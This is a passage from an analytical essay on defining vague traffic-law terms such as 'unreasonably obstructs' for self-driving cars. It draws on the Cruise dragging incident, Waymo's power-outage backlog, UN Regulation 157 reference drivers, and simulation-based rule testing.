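The method's weak point is its probabilities. If the chance of a crash with the lorry were 3 per cent instead of 5, the expected loss from braking would be 1.8 and the car should brake. Software probably could not estimate the risk from a particular lorry that precisely. A developer can test how often the decision changes when the estimates shift by a plausible amount, and choose an option, such as gentle braking, that works reasonably well across that range.

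The cost calculation may also be unfair, because it ignores who is responsible for a collision. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the lorry driver would be responsible for hitting the car. Under the cost calculation, someone who follows too closely can make the car drive over things it would otherwise stop for. That seems right if the only aim is to prevent injuries in this encounter, but it would be less attractive if drivers learned that they could tailgate self-driving cars without being held up.

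### Value judgements in weights and in lists

One objection to cost-based definitions is that their numbers contain value judgements that passengers and other road users can't see. In the example, costs of 0.1 and 100 mean that a thousand unnecessary stops are as bad as one collision with something solid. Whoever set the cost of the lorry crash at 60 also had to weigh harm to the car's passengers against harm to the lorry driver. In the construction-zone recall, the public didn't learn that the software's priorities were wrong until cars had driven into closed lanes.

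A class list also depends on such judgements, but they are harder to see. Uber's software did not treat an "other" object as an obstacle if it was off the car's path. This rule implied that braking needlessly for unknown objects was worse than occasionally failing to react to one. Suppressing braking for one second likewise reduced false alarms at the risk of stopping late. Nekrasov and colleagues also made a choice when they defined anomalies by the danger to the car and its passengers, and leaving animals off a class list is a choice about whether the car should react to them.

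The reply is correct, but weights and lists are not equally easy to check. Anybody can read a short list and notice that it has no class for animals. A weight of 60 means little without the other weights and some idea of how often each applies. But once the weights are written down, a critic can change one and calculate which verdicts change, which is hard to do with a list. If a network has learned the trade-off from examples, a critic may have no list or set of weights to inspect and may have to judge by the car's behaviour alone.

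Using weighted costs alone also allows a large enough saving in delay to outweigh a small risk to a pedestrian, a trade that a list can rule out. Most people would probably accept some such risk, since they accept cars driving past pavements, but not when the car has recognised a person in its path. A developer can combine the two methods, much as in the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, by ranking a rule against hitting people, vehicles and fixed structures above everything else and using expected costs only for the remaining objects. Such a rule would have stopped the car in the Phoenix alley, whatever the damage score, if the software had recognised the pole as a pole.

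## Deciding when stopping is safe and when it blocks others

When a self-driving car can't determine whether something is an obstacle, or whether it can pass safely, it usually slows down or stops. Stopping is only cautious in a suitable place. If the car stops in a live lane, another vehicle may hit it, and it may hold up everyone behind it, including people for whom a delay is dangerous. So a developer who defines a safe place to stop must also decide when a stopped car is an obstruction.

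### What the standards leave open

Engineers call the car's fallback state the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a "stable, stopped condition". A person or the automated driving system may put the car in this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

The definition of the minimal risk condition requires the car to be stationary, but not in any particular place. A note to the definition allows the system to stop in its current path, leave the active lane or return to a depot, depending on what has failed and on the driving conditions. A car can therefore reach the minimal risk condition in a car park or in the middle lane of a motorway. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name.

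Other definitions are similar. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, refers to the risk of a collision "or other loss". It is unclear whether a long delay for an ambulance might count as a loss. Connected Automated Driving, a European reference site, gives two examples of how the right stop depends on the situation. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway may pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner may stop immediately.

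In a post for Stanford CIS (2022), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, Bryant Walker Smith proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best state the car can reach, given any limits of its automated driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition takes account of the vehicle and the surroundings but ignores the limits of the driving system. He compares them in three cases:

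| What happens | Attainable | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys the sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

In the third case, the vehicle could still reach the shoulder, but the driving system can't detect whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but Smith still counts that as a failure of the system. Without this distinction, he argues, the standard becomes circular. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If that condition is whatever state the system can reach, a system that always stops in its lane will always meet the requirement.

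Under the minimum standard Smith proposes for developers, the car should stop outside the active lanes unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. He admits that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. The proposal also does not specify which of several places outside the lanes is best. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) provides a taxonomy of stops, which should at least help companies use the same terms.

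In practice each company has to write its own rules. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis, ranked faults by how much driving ability the car had left, without considering who was waiting behind it. According to Cruise's report to a California regulator (2024), a car with a moderate fault would pull over to a "safe location" at the side of the road. With a worse fault it would slow down gradually while avoiding high-risk areas such as intersections, and with the worst it would stop quickly in its lane.

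### A car that was too slow

A car can obstruct traffic without stopping. In 2015, police in California pulled over a Google car driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Prakken reports in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* that Google had limited its cars to 25 mph on such roads for safety reasons, and that the police considered this a breach of a state rule. The rule forbids driving so slowly as to "impede or block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", except where the lower speed is "necessary for safe operation, because of a grade, or in compliance with law".

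| Words in the rule | What a car could measure | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "impede or block" | How many vehicles are behind it, and how much time they lose | How much lost time counts |
| "normal and reasonable movement" | The usual speed on that road | Whether the usual speed is reasonable, for instance if most drivers exceed the limit |
| "necessary for safe operation" | Visibility, grip and stopping distance | How much risk is acceptable, and whether the car's own limitations count |
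| "because of a grade" | The slope | Very little |
| "in compliance with law" | Signs and speed limits | Very little, once the law is encoded |

A car takes 150 seconds to travel a mile at 24 mph, compared with about 103 seconds at the speed limit, so each driver in the queue lost up to 47 seconds per mile. The same speed would have delayed nobody on an empty road. A definition of "impede" therefore needs to include the traffic as well as the car's speed.

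The hardest part is deciding whether the car's own limitations count as an excuse. If Google's software could drive safely only at 25 mph, the low speed was necessary for that car. But by that reasoning, a company with worse software would have more freedom to hold up traffic, and few people would accept poor eyesight as an excuse from a human driver. Smith's expected condition avoids this problem because it excludes the limits of the driving system. The temporal-logic rule on slow driving by Maierhofer and colleagues avoids it too, since under that rule only a slow vehicle ahead excuses driving slowly.

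### Pulling over with a person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an unoccupied Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

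The report Cruise filed includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Both are reasons to be cautious about its conclusion that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Its findings about what happened next are more credible because they count against Cruise.

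After a collision, Cruise's software estimated which part of the car the impact had affected and how serious the injury might be, and used these estimates to choose a response. In this case it located the woman inaccurately and mistook a frontal collision for a side collision. That triggered an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre to take the car out of active traffic, instead of an emergency stop.

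The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move even for that manoeuvre. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the spot as a result. Two definitions had therefore failed, one for a type of collision and one for an acceptable place to stop.

After a collision, the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person, so it didn't need to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. This was a sensible precaution, but the software still had to locate her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but never classified or tracked them, and the car stopped only after detecting that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others.

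Cruise explained in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the car's response to a collision was meant to minimise safety risks "and other disruption". It recalled 950 driving systems and updated the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because of earlier public criticism for blocking traffic. This is conjecture, though it fits the wording of the recall report. He recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. A short wait would have let them intervene, though it would have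 delayed other traffic by a few more seconds.

### Blocked fire crews and dark traffic lights

The earlier criticism had some basis. Koopman writes that numerous incidents before the crash had caused tension between Cruise and the city, especially when Cruise cars interfered with emergency crews or held up traffic. He also cites an August 2023 newspaper report about a long line of Cruise cars that came to a standstill in the North Beach district.

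A car that stops when in doubt is most likely to stop at an emergency scene, where it does the most harm, because its software may fail to interpret hoses, flares, parked fire engines and people giving hand signals. A fire crew can't wait for a remote assistant to work out what the car should do.

The December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, which at one point affected 130,000 electricity customers, put many self-driving cars in uncertain situations at the same time. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes social media videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

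Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. During a power cut one Saturday, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, which delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when it had fewer cars. It paused the service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and began to give them information about power cuts so that they would cross more decisively.

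This explanation is plausible, but Waymo didn't publish how many cars waited or for how long. Calculating how often the system failed requires a count of the failures as well as the total of 7,000 crossings.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If the cars send 30 requests a minute, nobody waits long. But a power cut affects many junctions at once and could double this to 60, in which case the backlog would grow by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests would be waiting, and a car that sent a new one would wait 15 minutes for an answer.

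In another post for Stanford CIS, Smith observed that some of the waiting driverless taxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

After the Cruise crash, Koopman recommended that a car should wait for a person before moving. After the power cut, Waymo changed its software so that cars would wait less. Both are reasonable because the cars had stopped for different reasons. When a car has just hit something that may be a person, moving even slightly could be disastrous. At a dark traffic light, drivers ordinarily take turns crossing, and the risk is much smaller. A rule based only on how long the car had been stopped would get one of these cases wrong.

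### A definition of "unreasonably obstructs"

The Australian rule against unreasonably obstructing others leaves "unreasonably" to judgement. For a self-driving car, the term can be defined by how much the car delays others, whom it delays, why it is there and whether it could reach a better place.

Suppose that a car is standing in the road or moving unusually slowly. Let *m* be something else that it could lawfully do, such as going on or pulling in to the kerb. The definition then needs four quantities:

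- *s*ᵢ, the seconds of delay that *m* would save road user *i*
- *w*ᵢ, a weight for that road user, with 1 for an ordinary driver
- *p*, the extra probability that *m* injures somebody
- *K*, the number of seconds of ordinary delay that count as much as one injury

The car is obstructing others unreasonably if, for at least one such *m* with *p* below a fixed ceiling,

Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ > *Kp*.

The left side is the total weighted delay the car could avoid, and the right side is the risk it would have to take to do so. The reason for stopping affects both the risk and the list of possible moves. A red light or a police officer's signal removes "going on" from the list, while a person who may be under the car makes *p* very high for every move. Without the ceiling, a long queue could justify almost any risk.

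The car can only estimate *p*, so it should use a range for each move. If the inequality holds for some move even at the top of its range, the term applies. If the inequality fails for every move even at the bottom of its range, the term doesn't apply. Otherwise, whether the term applies is undecided.

Suppose a car has stopped at a dark traffic light and is waiting for confirmation. The figures here are invented. Let *K* be 50 million, so that one injury counts the same as 50 million people each losing a second. Crossing without confirmation adds a 2 to 10 in a million chance of an injury, equivalent to 100 to 500 seconds of delay. Pulling in to the kerb adds a tenth of that risk, equivalent to 10 to 50 seconds. Either move would spare the people behind the car the entire wait. An ambulance has a weight of 100.

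| Behind the car | Expected wait | Weighted delay | Unreasonable if there is room at the kerb? | Unreasonable if there isn't? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 minutes | 0 | No | No |
| One car | 20 seconds | 20 | Undecided | No |
| One car | 15 minutes | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| Five cars | 2 minutes | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| Ambulance | 20 seconds | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |

On an empty road, the car can wait indefinitely without obstructing anyone. With the ambulance behind it, even 20 seconds is too long. Pulling in to the kerb is then better than crossing, because it prevents the same delay at less risk. If parked cars fill the kerb, the car should cross, as long as the risk is below the ceiling.

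The weight of 100 is hard to justify precisely, but the result doesn't depend much on it. With a weight of 10, the delay would still count as 200 seconds, which is enough to require pulling in, though crossing would become undecided.

The two rows with a single car behind show why the expected wait matters. The car can't observe it, but the company knows how many requests are waiting and how quickly its staff answer them, so it could send each car an estimate. The car would then pull in or cross earlier during a power cut than on an ordinary day, without a special definition for power cuts.

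If a car has just run over somebody, even a one-in-ten chance that the person is underneath and that moving would injure her further makes the right side of the inequality equivalent to 5 million seconds of delay. That risk is also far above any sensible ceiling. Under this definition, the car should therefore stay where it is, but only if *p* accounts for a person who was being tracked a moment earlier and has disappeared. Cruise's software had the wrong position for the woman, so this definition could have failed too with that input.

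There are also two ways to calculate *p*. One uses the actual car, with its current sensors and uncertainty, and is right for deciding what the car should do. The other uses a competent driving system in the same vehicle and surroundings, as in Smith's expected condition, and is better for judging the company. A car that can't interpret a junction may be right to wait, even though its operator is still responsible for an unreasonable obstruction. Under the second calculation, long waits at dark traffic lights would probably count against Waymo, because it designed its cars to treat these junctions as four-way stops.

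When several driverless cars stand in a line, each has to count the delay to everyone in the queue. If each counts only the delay to the vehicle directly behind it, they may all calculate that they are causing little delay.

### When avoiding danger means impeding traffic

At a dark traffic light with a queue behind the car, crossing may cause danger and waiting may impede others, and Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids both. An encoder who translated the article literally would write:

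- crossing may cause danger ⇒ [F] cross
- waiting may impede traffic ⇒ [F] wait

If these are the only options, the car has no lawful one. A program using defeasible logic would reach no result, because nothing ranks one prohibition above the other. Prakken describes general principles that resolve many conflicts in Dutch traffic law. For example, a statute prevails over a lower regulation, and a specific rule prevails over a general one. These principles don't help here, because both prohibitions are in the same article and equally general.

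If the designer always ranked danger above impediment, the car would wait far too often, or drive like Google's car in 2015. It is more practical to weigh the two against each other and set a ceiling on risk. This means reading "may cause danger" as "may cause more danger than the delay justifies", which a Dutch court might not accept. Dutch liability law is strict on motorists who hit pedestrians or cyclists, which suggests a high value of *K*.

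Other Dutch traffic rules can shorten the list of possible stopping places. Drivers may not stop on a crossing, a railway crossing or a cycle lane, or in a tunnel. A designer can encode these bans directly, so that the car has to judge only the remaining places.

The car can often avoid the conflict by acting earlier. Prakken argues that designers should concentrate less on dilemmas and more on careful driving that prevents them, without slowing traffic too much. A car travelling at 30 km/h that detects a dark traffic light 80 metres ahead has almost ten seconds before it gets there. If it asks for confirmation at once and gets an answer in eight seconds, nobody has to wait. If the company expects the answer to take minutes, the car can turn off or pull in before it reaches the junction.

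An impediment can also be a danger, as in the ambulance example. Most drivers in a queue lose only time, but the same delay may worsen a patient's injury or cause their death. If a designer ranks danger above impediment and counts only collisions as danger, the car may stay in front of the ambulance to avoid a much smaller risk at the junction.

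## Setting thresholds from human driving and testing them

To define "unreasonably obstructs", a company has to choose how much weight to give an ambulance and how much delay to treat as equivalent to an injury, and it has to be able to defend those figures. It can take them from recordings of how people drive, or from a reference driver, which is a model of how a competent human would react. Someone then has to check whether the finished definition gives the right answers.

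### Learning "impede" from lane changes

Chinese law allows a driver to change lanes only if this doesn't "impede the normal running" of other vehicles in the lanes involved. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a monitor for such rules and took its thresholds from recorded traffic. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) describe this work in their survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, as finding the sideways movement that typically amounts to interference. But the original method uses sideways movement only as evidence that another driver has reacted, and the resulting threshold is a distance.

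Yu and colleagues start from two principles. A lane change shouldn't lead to a crash, and it shouldn't make other drivers change what they are doing. They applied these to about five hours of aerial recordings from four congested Chinese highways, with 53,761 vehicle paths:

1. They measured how far vehicles wander when they are simply keeping to their lane. The normal range, two standard deviations either side of the average, ran from 0.58 metres on one side of the lane's centre to 0.37 metres on the other.
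2. They counted the vehicle behind as disturbed if it left this range during the lane change or braked at more than 0.7 m/s². The braking figure comes from a UN regulation, under which brake lights should stay off during gentler slowing.
3. They discarded cases in which the vehicle behind was already braking or outside the range, or did not stay in its lane. This left 767 lane changes, of which 33 had clearly disturbed the driver behind.
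4. They searched for the straight line that best separated the disturbed drivers from the others, using the distance between the vehicles and the difference in speed.

The resulting minimum distance in metres is

*d* = 13.6 − 3.4Δ*v*,

where Δ*v* is the speed of the car changing lanes minus the speed of the vehicle behind, in metres per second. If both travel at the same speed, the car needs 13.6 metres. If the vehicle behind is 5 m/s faster, it needs 30.6. The distance never exceeds 50 metres, and it falls to zero when the car is at least 4 m/s faster.

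This line misses 8 of the 33 disturbing lane changes and flags 160 of the other 734. Only 25 of the 185 lane changes it marks as breaches, about one in seven, clearly disturbed anyone. That is a poor result for a monitor meant to support enforcement, which Yu and colleagues say should rarely accuse lawful drivers. They chose the line by maximising a weighted score, and their published total implies that catching one disturbing lane change counted about as much as clearing 17 harmless ones. A different weight would have changed which lane changes count as impeding.

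The formula also doesn't account for how fast the two vehicles are going. When both travel at the same speed, 13.6 metres is a gap of 1.6 seconds at 30 km/h but only 0.4 seconds at 120 km/h. The formula may describe slow, dense traffic fairly well, but using it on an open motorway would be risky.

Yu and colleagues set other thresholds in a similar way. Over 99 per cent of vehicles that changed lanes were on the line for no more than 6 seconds, so they count any longer time as driving on the line. A driver turning left at a junction should leave 3.4 seconds between reaching the point where the paths cross and an oncoming vehicle reaching it. They think it is no coincidence that 3.4 is also the slope of the lane-change line. But they accepted a false-positive rate of up to 24 per cent for one threshold and 6 per cent for the other, and both thresholds move when those rates change, so the match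 is weak evidence of a general rule.

A developer could use the same method for the delivery van by filming cars as they go round parked vehicles and noting when oncoming drivers brake or swerve. If the 3.4 seconds applied here too, an oncoming car at 50 km/h would have to be at least 47 metres away when the self-driving car cleared the narrow stretch.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

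UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, publishes Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. It includes two models of a careful and competent driver, which testers use to decide whether a collision was preventable. If the model driver would have avoided the collision, the self-driving car has to avoid it too.

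One model first takes its foot off the accelerator and then brakes hard. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) gives its values as 0.4 m/s² while coasting and 7.59 m/s² under braking. The other model anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it, using these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.75 s |
| Comfortable braking | 4 m/s² |
| Hardest braking | 6 m/s² |
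| Rate at which braking builds up | 12.65 m/s³ |
| Hardest braking by the other vehicle | 7 m/s² |
| Gap to leave once both have stopped | 2 m |

Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a car doing 15 m/s starts moving into its lane. The anticipating driver first checks whether the two paths are likely to meet, and then whether the gap is long enough. At these speeds it reacts to any gap under about 85 metres. For a 70-metre gap it aims to brake at about 2 m/s², and for a 40-metre gap at about 4 m/s². Below 20 metres it brakes harder than is comfortable, and below about 16 metres it aims for the full 6 m/s².

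*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) contains a formula that shows whether braking will be enough. The time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, must be at least

Δ*v*/(2*a*) + *τ*/2 + *r*,

where Δ*v* is now the speed at which the gap is closing, *a* the braking, *τ* the time the braking takes to build up and *r* the reaction time. At 6 m/s² the build-up takes 0.47 seconds, so the driver needs

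10/12 + 0.47/2 + 0.75 = 1.82 seconds,

or about 18 metres. If the gap is 25 metres when the model driver identifies the risk, it avoids the collision with comfortable braking alone, which needs about 22. If the gap is 15 metres, it hits the other car at a relative speed of about 22 km/h. The regulation then classes the collision as unpreventable, and the self-driving car doesn't fail for having had it.

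A reaction time means little unless we know when it starts. Another part of Regulation 157 sets a limit for cut-ins directly, assuming a reaction time of only 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 m/s². In the example, this gives a limit of 1.18 seconds, or 12 metres, which applies from the point at which the other car has intruded into the lane. The 2021 text, on the legal database Lexploria, adds that the other car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The gap shrinks by 7 metres in that time, so the self-driving car had about 19 metres when the movement began. That is close to the 18 metres the model driver needs, even though the 12-metre limit looks more demanding.

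Drivers seem to wait for a clear sign that another car is cutting in before they brake. *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (2019) found that, in 249 normal and 77 dangerous cut-ins, most drivers began to brake when the other car reached the lane line, and very few braked earlier.

The regulation's driver models may also be less careful than their name suggests. When researchers simulated both models in 38 near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving, the models behaved rather differently from the real drivers, and one generally braked later. If a reference driver brakes too late, the standard is too lenient because collisions that real people avoided count as unpreventable.

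### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, for non-impaired with eyes always on the conflict. Its reaction time depends on how quickly the scene departs from what the driver would have expected. The model responds later to a car that drifts slowly towards the lane than to one that suddenly brakes hard, because the surprise builds gradually. This largely removes the need to pick a moment from which to measure reaction time for each type of conflict.

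In 2022 Waymo reported simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes in which the simulated vehicle had to respond to someone else's mistake. Waymo's driving system avoided 75 per cent of the collisions, and NIEON, its model of an attentive human driver, avoided 62.5 per cent. Waymo built both, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence. But NIEON is a demanding benchmark in at least one respect, since no real driver is always looking in the right place.

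Both reference drivers show how quickly a person would brake once a conflict has begun, but not whether a careful driver would have avoided it by slowing down earlier.

### Whether ordinary driving is a good enough standard

Thresholds learned from traffic may reflect common practices that are unsafe or unlawful. If most people tailgate, software that copies them will too. Manas and colleagues reply that courts also judge what is reasonable by how people normally behave, not by absolute thresholds. A monitor that classified most drivers as unreasonable would not match how people use the word.

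The data on following distance support the objection more than the reply. Chinese law requires a gap of at least 50 metres on a highway at speeds below 100 km/h, and Yu and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the vehicles they checked broke this rule. One was travelling at 55.5 km/h only 19.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead, a gap of about 1.3 seconds. A threshold based on what most drivers did would allow gaps shorter than the legal minimum. Ordinary driving can help to interpret a vague word in the law, but it can't replace a number the law already sets.

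The 84 per cent figure suggests that the encoded rule lacks an exception for dense traffic, a bit like those that the German word "generally" leaves unspecified. The roads were congested, and a queue with 50 metres between vehicles would be absurd, so the figure doesn't show that all these people were driving dangerously.

Yu and colleagues' monitor found that 95 per cent of vehicles broke the speed rules. The researchers attribute this mainly to congestion, which kept vehicles below the minimum speeds the rules set, such as 100 km/h in the left lane of a two-lane carriageway. The result therefore gives no reason to raise a speed limit.

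Manas and colleagues describe a project that allowed cars to exceed the speed limit by 5 per cent, to match how the police enforce it, so a car could drive at 52.5 km/h where the limit is 50. This may be sensible for deciding when to report a breach, but it is less convincing as a target speed. If cars drove at the tolerated speed and somebody then reset the threshold to 5 per cent above the speed of traffic, the threshold would rise each time. Applying the allowance five times would raise it to almost 64 km/h.

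Recorded driving seems to be better evidence for what "impede" and "obstruct" mean than for what "safe" means. The first two words concern the effect on other people, which a camera can often record as braking or swerving. However, drivers who are used to others cutting in may not react at all, and the monitor will then record no disturbance. "Safe" concerns crashes, which are so rare that five hours of traffic may not contain any. Thousands of people leaving a one-second gap without crashing doesn't show that the gap was safe. The distance formulas and reference drivers are therefore a better starting point for "safe", and traffic data are more useful for checking their assumptions about how people brake.

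### Running encoded rules on human traffic

Recorded traffic can also reveal mistakes in an encoding. Esterle and colleagues encoded German rules for roads with separate carriageways and tested them on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. They reasoned that a breach rate close to 100 per cent probably meant an error in the encoding, and the recordings helped them find errors in their atomic propositions. By that test, the 95 per cent breach rate for the speed rule in the other Chinese recordings should have prompted a recheck of the rule.

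Drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8 per cent of the time in the German recordings and about 4 per cent in the Chinese ones. Roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. About 1 per cent of vehicles in Germany and over 2 per cent in China failed to take turns merging where a lane ended.

These rates depend heavily on the counting method and the chosen values. A lane change lasts only an instant in this encoding, so unsafe lane changes take up almost none of the total driving time, even though they are 25 per cent of all lane changes. Esterle and colleagues also found far more distance breaches than an earlier check had, because they allowed for a reaction time of one second, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean the drivers were worse.

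German law allows a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle being overtaken. Esterle and colleagues took this to mean at least 10 km/h faster. The figure comes from a court decision about lorries, and they applied it to cars because they had nothing better. The drivers recorded in China broke this rule much more often than those in Germany, but they were not subject to German law, and the traffic was different. Somebody has to look at the recordings to tell whether the definition or the driver is at fault, as with the motorway monitors of Maierhofer and colleagues.

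### Searching for breaches in simulation

Unusual situations are rare in ordinary traffic, so a developer may have to create them. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) describe a program that searches a simulator for situations in which driving software breaks encoded traffic law. They tested two versions of Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, against Chinese law.

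The search uses a temporal logic that shows whether a drive breaks a rule and by what margin it breaks or obeys it. If the rule is to stay below 80 km/h, a drive that peaks at 85 breaks it by 5, and one that peaks at 70 stays 10 below the limit. The program runs a set of random scenes, keeps those that come closest to breaking a rule, and varies them by changing the weather, the time of day, or the position and speed of other vehicles. It also works out the different ways to break each rule, 82 in total, and looks for an example of each.

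Sun and colleagues could express 57 of 60 relevant rules in their language, but the simulator could test only 24. It lacked railway tracks and arrow signals, for example, and could not test any of the 12 highway rules. Apollo broke 14 of the 24, and 173 of the tests ended in accidents. In some tests, Apollo misjudged the distance to a turning bus and hit it while overtaking. In others, it hesitated at a yellow light for so long that it crossed on red.

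The number of accidents doesn't measure how often Apollo would crash on the road, because the program deliberately searched for scenes that would make it fail. In runs of 420 tests, the program found an average of 23 of the 82 kinds of breach, only slightly more than the 20 found with random scenes. The simulator gave Apollo exact positions, so the tests covered its decisions but not its ability to recognise objects.

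Some of the breaches come from how the traffic rules were written as formulas. In the translation that Sun and colleagues give, vehicles "are allowed to pass" on green, but their formula turns this permission into a duty by requiring the car to be moving within two time steps if nobody else has priority. In one of the failures they report, Apollo stayed behind a stationary vehicle at a junction after the light had turned green. Going round may have been the better choice, but whether staying was unlawful depends on whether that vehicle was an obstruction, which isn't part of the formula.

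The rule for yellow lights has a similar weakness. When the car is within 3.5 units of the stop line, it must nearly stop within three steps, whatever its speed. If the units are metres and seconds, a car doing 50 km/h would satisfy the rule by braking hard and stopping about 9 metres past the line. Sun and colleagues let users change these values, but a search can only find breaches of the rule as written.

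A more recent series of tests also measures excessive caution. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) put the open-source driving software Autoware through 108 cut-ins. Autoware passed with no collisions, but 98 of the runs were graded "ultra-conservative". In 17 low-risk runs it braked far harder than the 0.16 to 0.90 m/s² required, and after each cut-in it took about 15 seconds to return to its earlier speed.

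### Changing one fact at a time

A definition can give the right answer for the wrong reason. If every parked van in a set of test scenes has its hazard lights on, a program that checks only for flashing lights will score well. Paired tests are meant to catch this. A developer decides whether changing one fact in a scene should change the verdict, then makes the change and compares the results.

| Original scene | Changed fact | Should the verdict change? |
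|---|---|---|
| Van with hazard lights on, driver in a shop | The lights are off | No, it is still an obstruction |
| The same van | It is now yellow | No |
| The same van | The driver is at the wheel, last in a queue at a red light | Yes, it is no longer an obstruction |
| Five-second pass, oncoming car 80 metres from where the self-driving car pulls back in, at 50 km/h | The oncoming car is doing 60 km/h | Yes, the pass is no longer safe |
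| Pass at 20 km/h, man with boxes in full view on the pavement | He has gone behind the van | Yes, unless the car slows down |

The sufficient condition suggested earlier for a monitor fails the first of these tests, because without hazard lights its result changes from "obstruction" to "undecided". The developer can decide whether to keep the condition this cautious or accept other evidence in place of hazard lights.

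A developer should count a pair as passed only when both verdicts are right. A program that always answers "obstruction" gets half the scenes right in pairs where the verdict should change, but it passes none of those pairs. Pairs also help identify which fact is behind a disagreement. The Queensland drivers and program agreed on only 59 per cent of borderline cases, but that figure doesn't show which fact they treated differently. If people change their answer when the man disappears behind the van and the program doesn't, it is fairly clear that the program isn't accounting for his being out of sight.

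Somebody still has to decide the right answer for paired tests, and people may disagree about a word like "reasonable". Changing one fact at a time is also hard. The third test in the table changes both the driver's position and the queue, so a careful tester would split it into two. Developers can only write pairs for facts they have thought of, so paired tests don't solve the qualification problem.

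### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful moments, and that one moment in a thousand is a breach. In a million moments there are then 1,000 breaches and 999,000 lawful moments. The monitor flags 990 of the breaches, but it also flags 9,990 lawful moments. The share of its alarms that are right is

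990 / (990 + 9,990) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 per cent.

The same monitor would look much better in a test where half the moments were breaches, because 99 per cent of its alarms would be right. A search like LawBreaker deliberately raises the share of breaches, so the proportion of correct alarms in such a test doesn't show what the proportion would be in ordinary driving.

False alarms would be an even bigger problem for the Queensland program, which classifies a whole manoeuvre as unlawful if it flags a single time step. If each time step in a lawful manoeuvre had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false flag, a manoeuvre of 222 time steps would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one.

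In the example with a million moments, catching the last 1 per cent of breaches would hardly help, but reducing the false flags from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make about 91 per cent of the alarms right. To reduce them, it is better to require a second sensor to agree than to require two flags in a row. Two flags in a row would bring the rate down to about 0.01 per cent if errors were independent, because two errors of 1 per cent would then coincide once in 10,000 times. But errors in neighbouring moments are rarely independent, since a dirty camera or a misplaced lane on the map can produce the same false flag for ten seconds.

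How much false alarms matter depends on how the alarms are used. A car that braked at every alarm would brake needlessly ten times for each real breach, and a regulator that issued fines automatically would mostly fine lawful driving. The same monitor is useful to a person reviewing recordings, who would find a breach in about one in eleven flagged clips, compared with one in a thousand of all clips.

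## Using language models to interpret the terms

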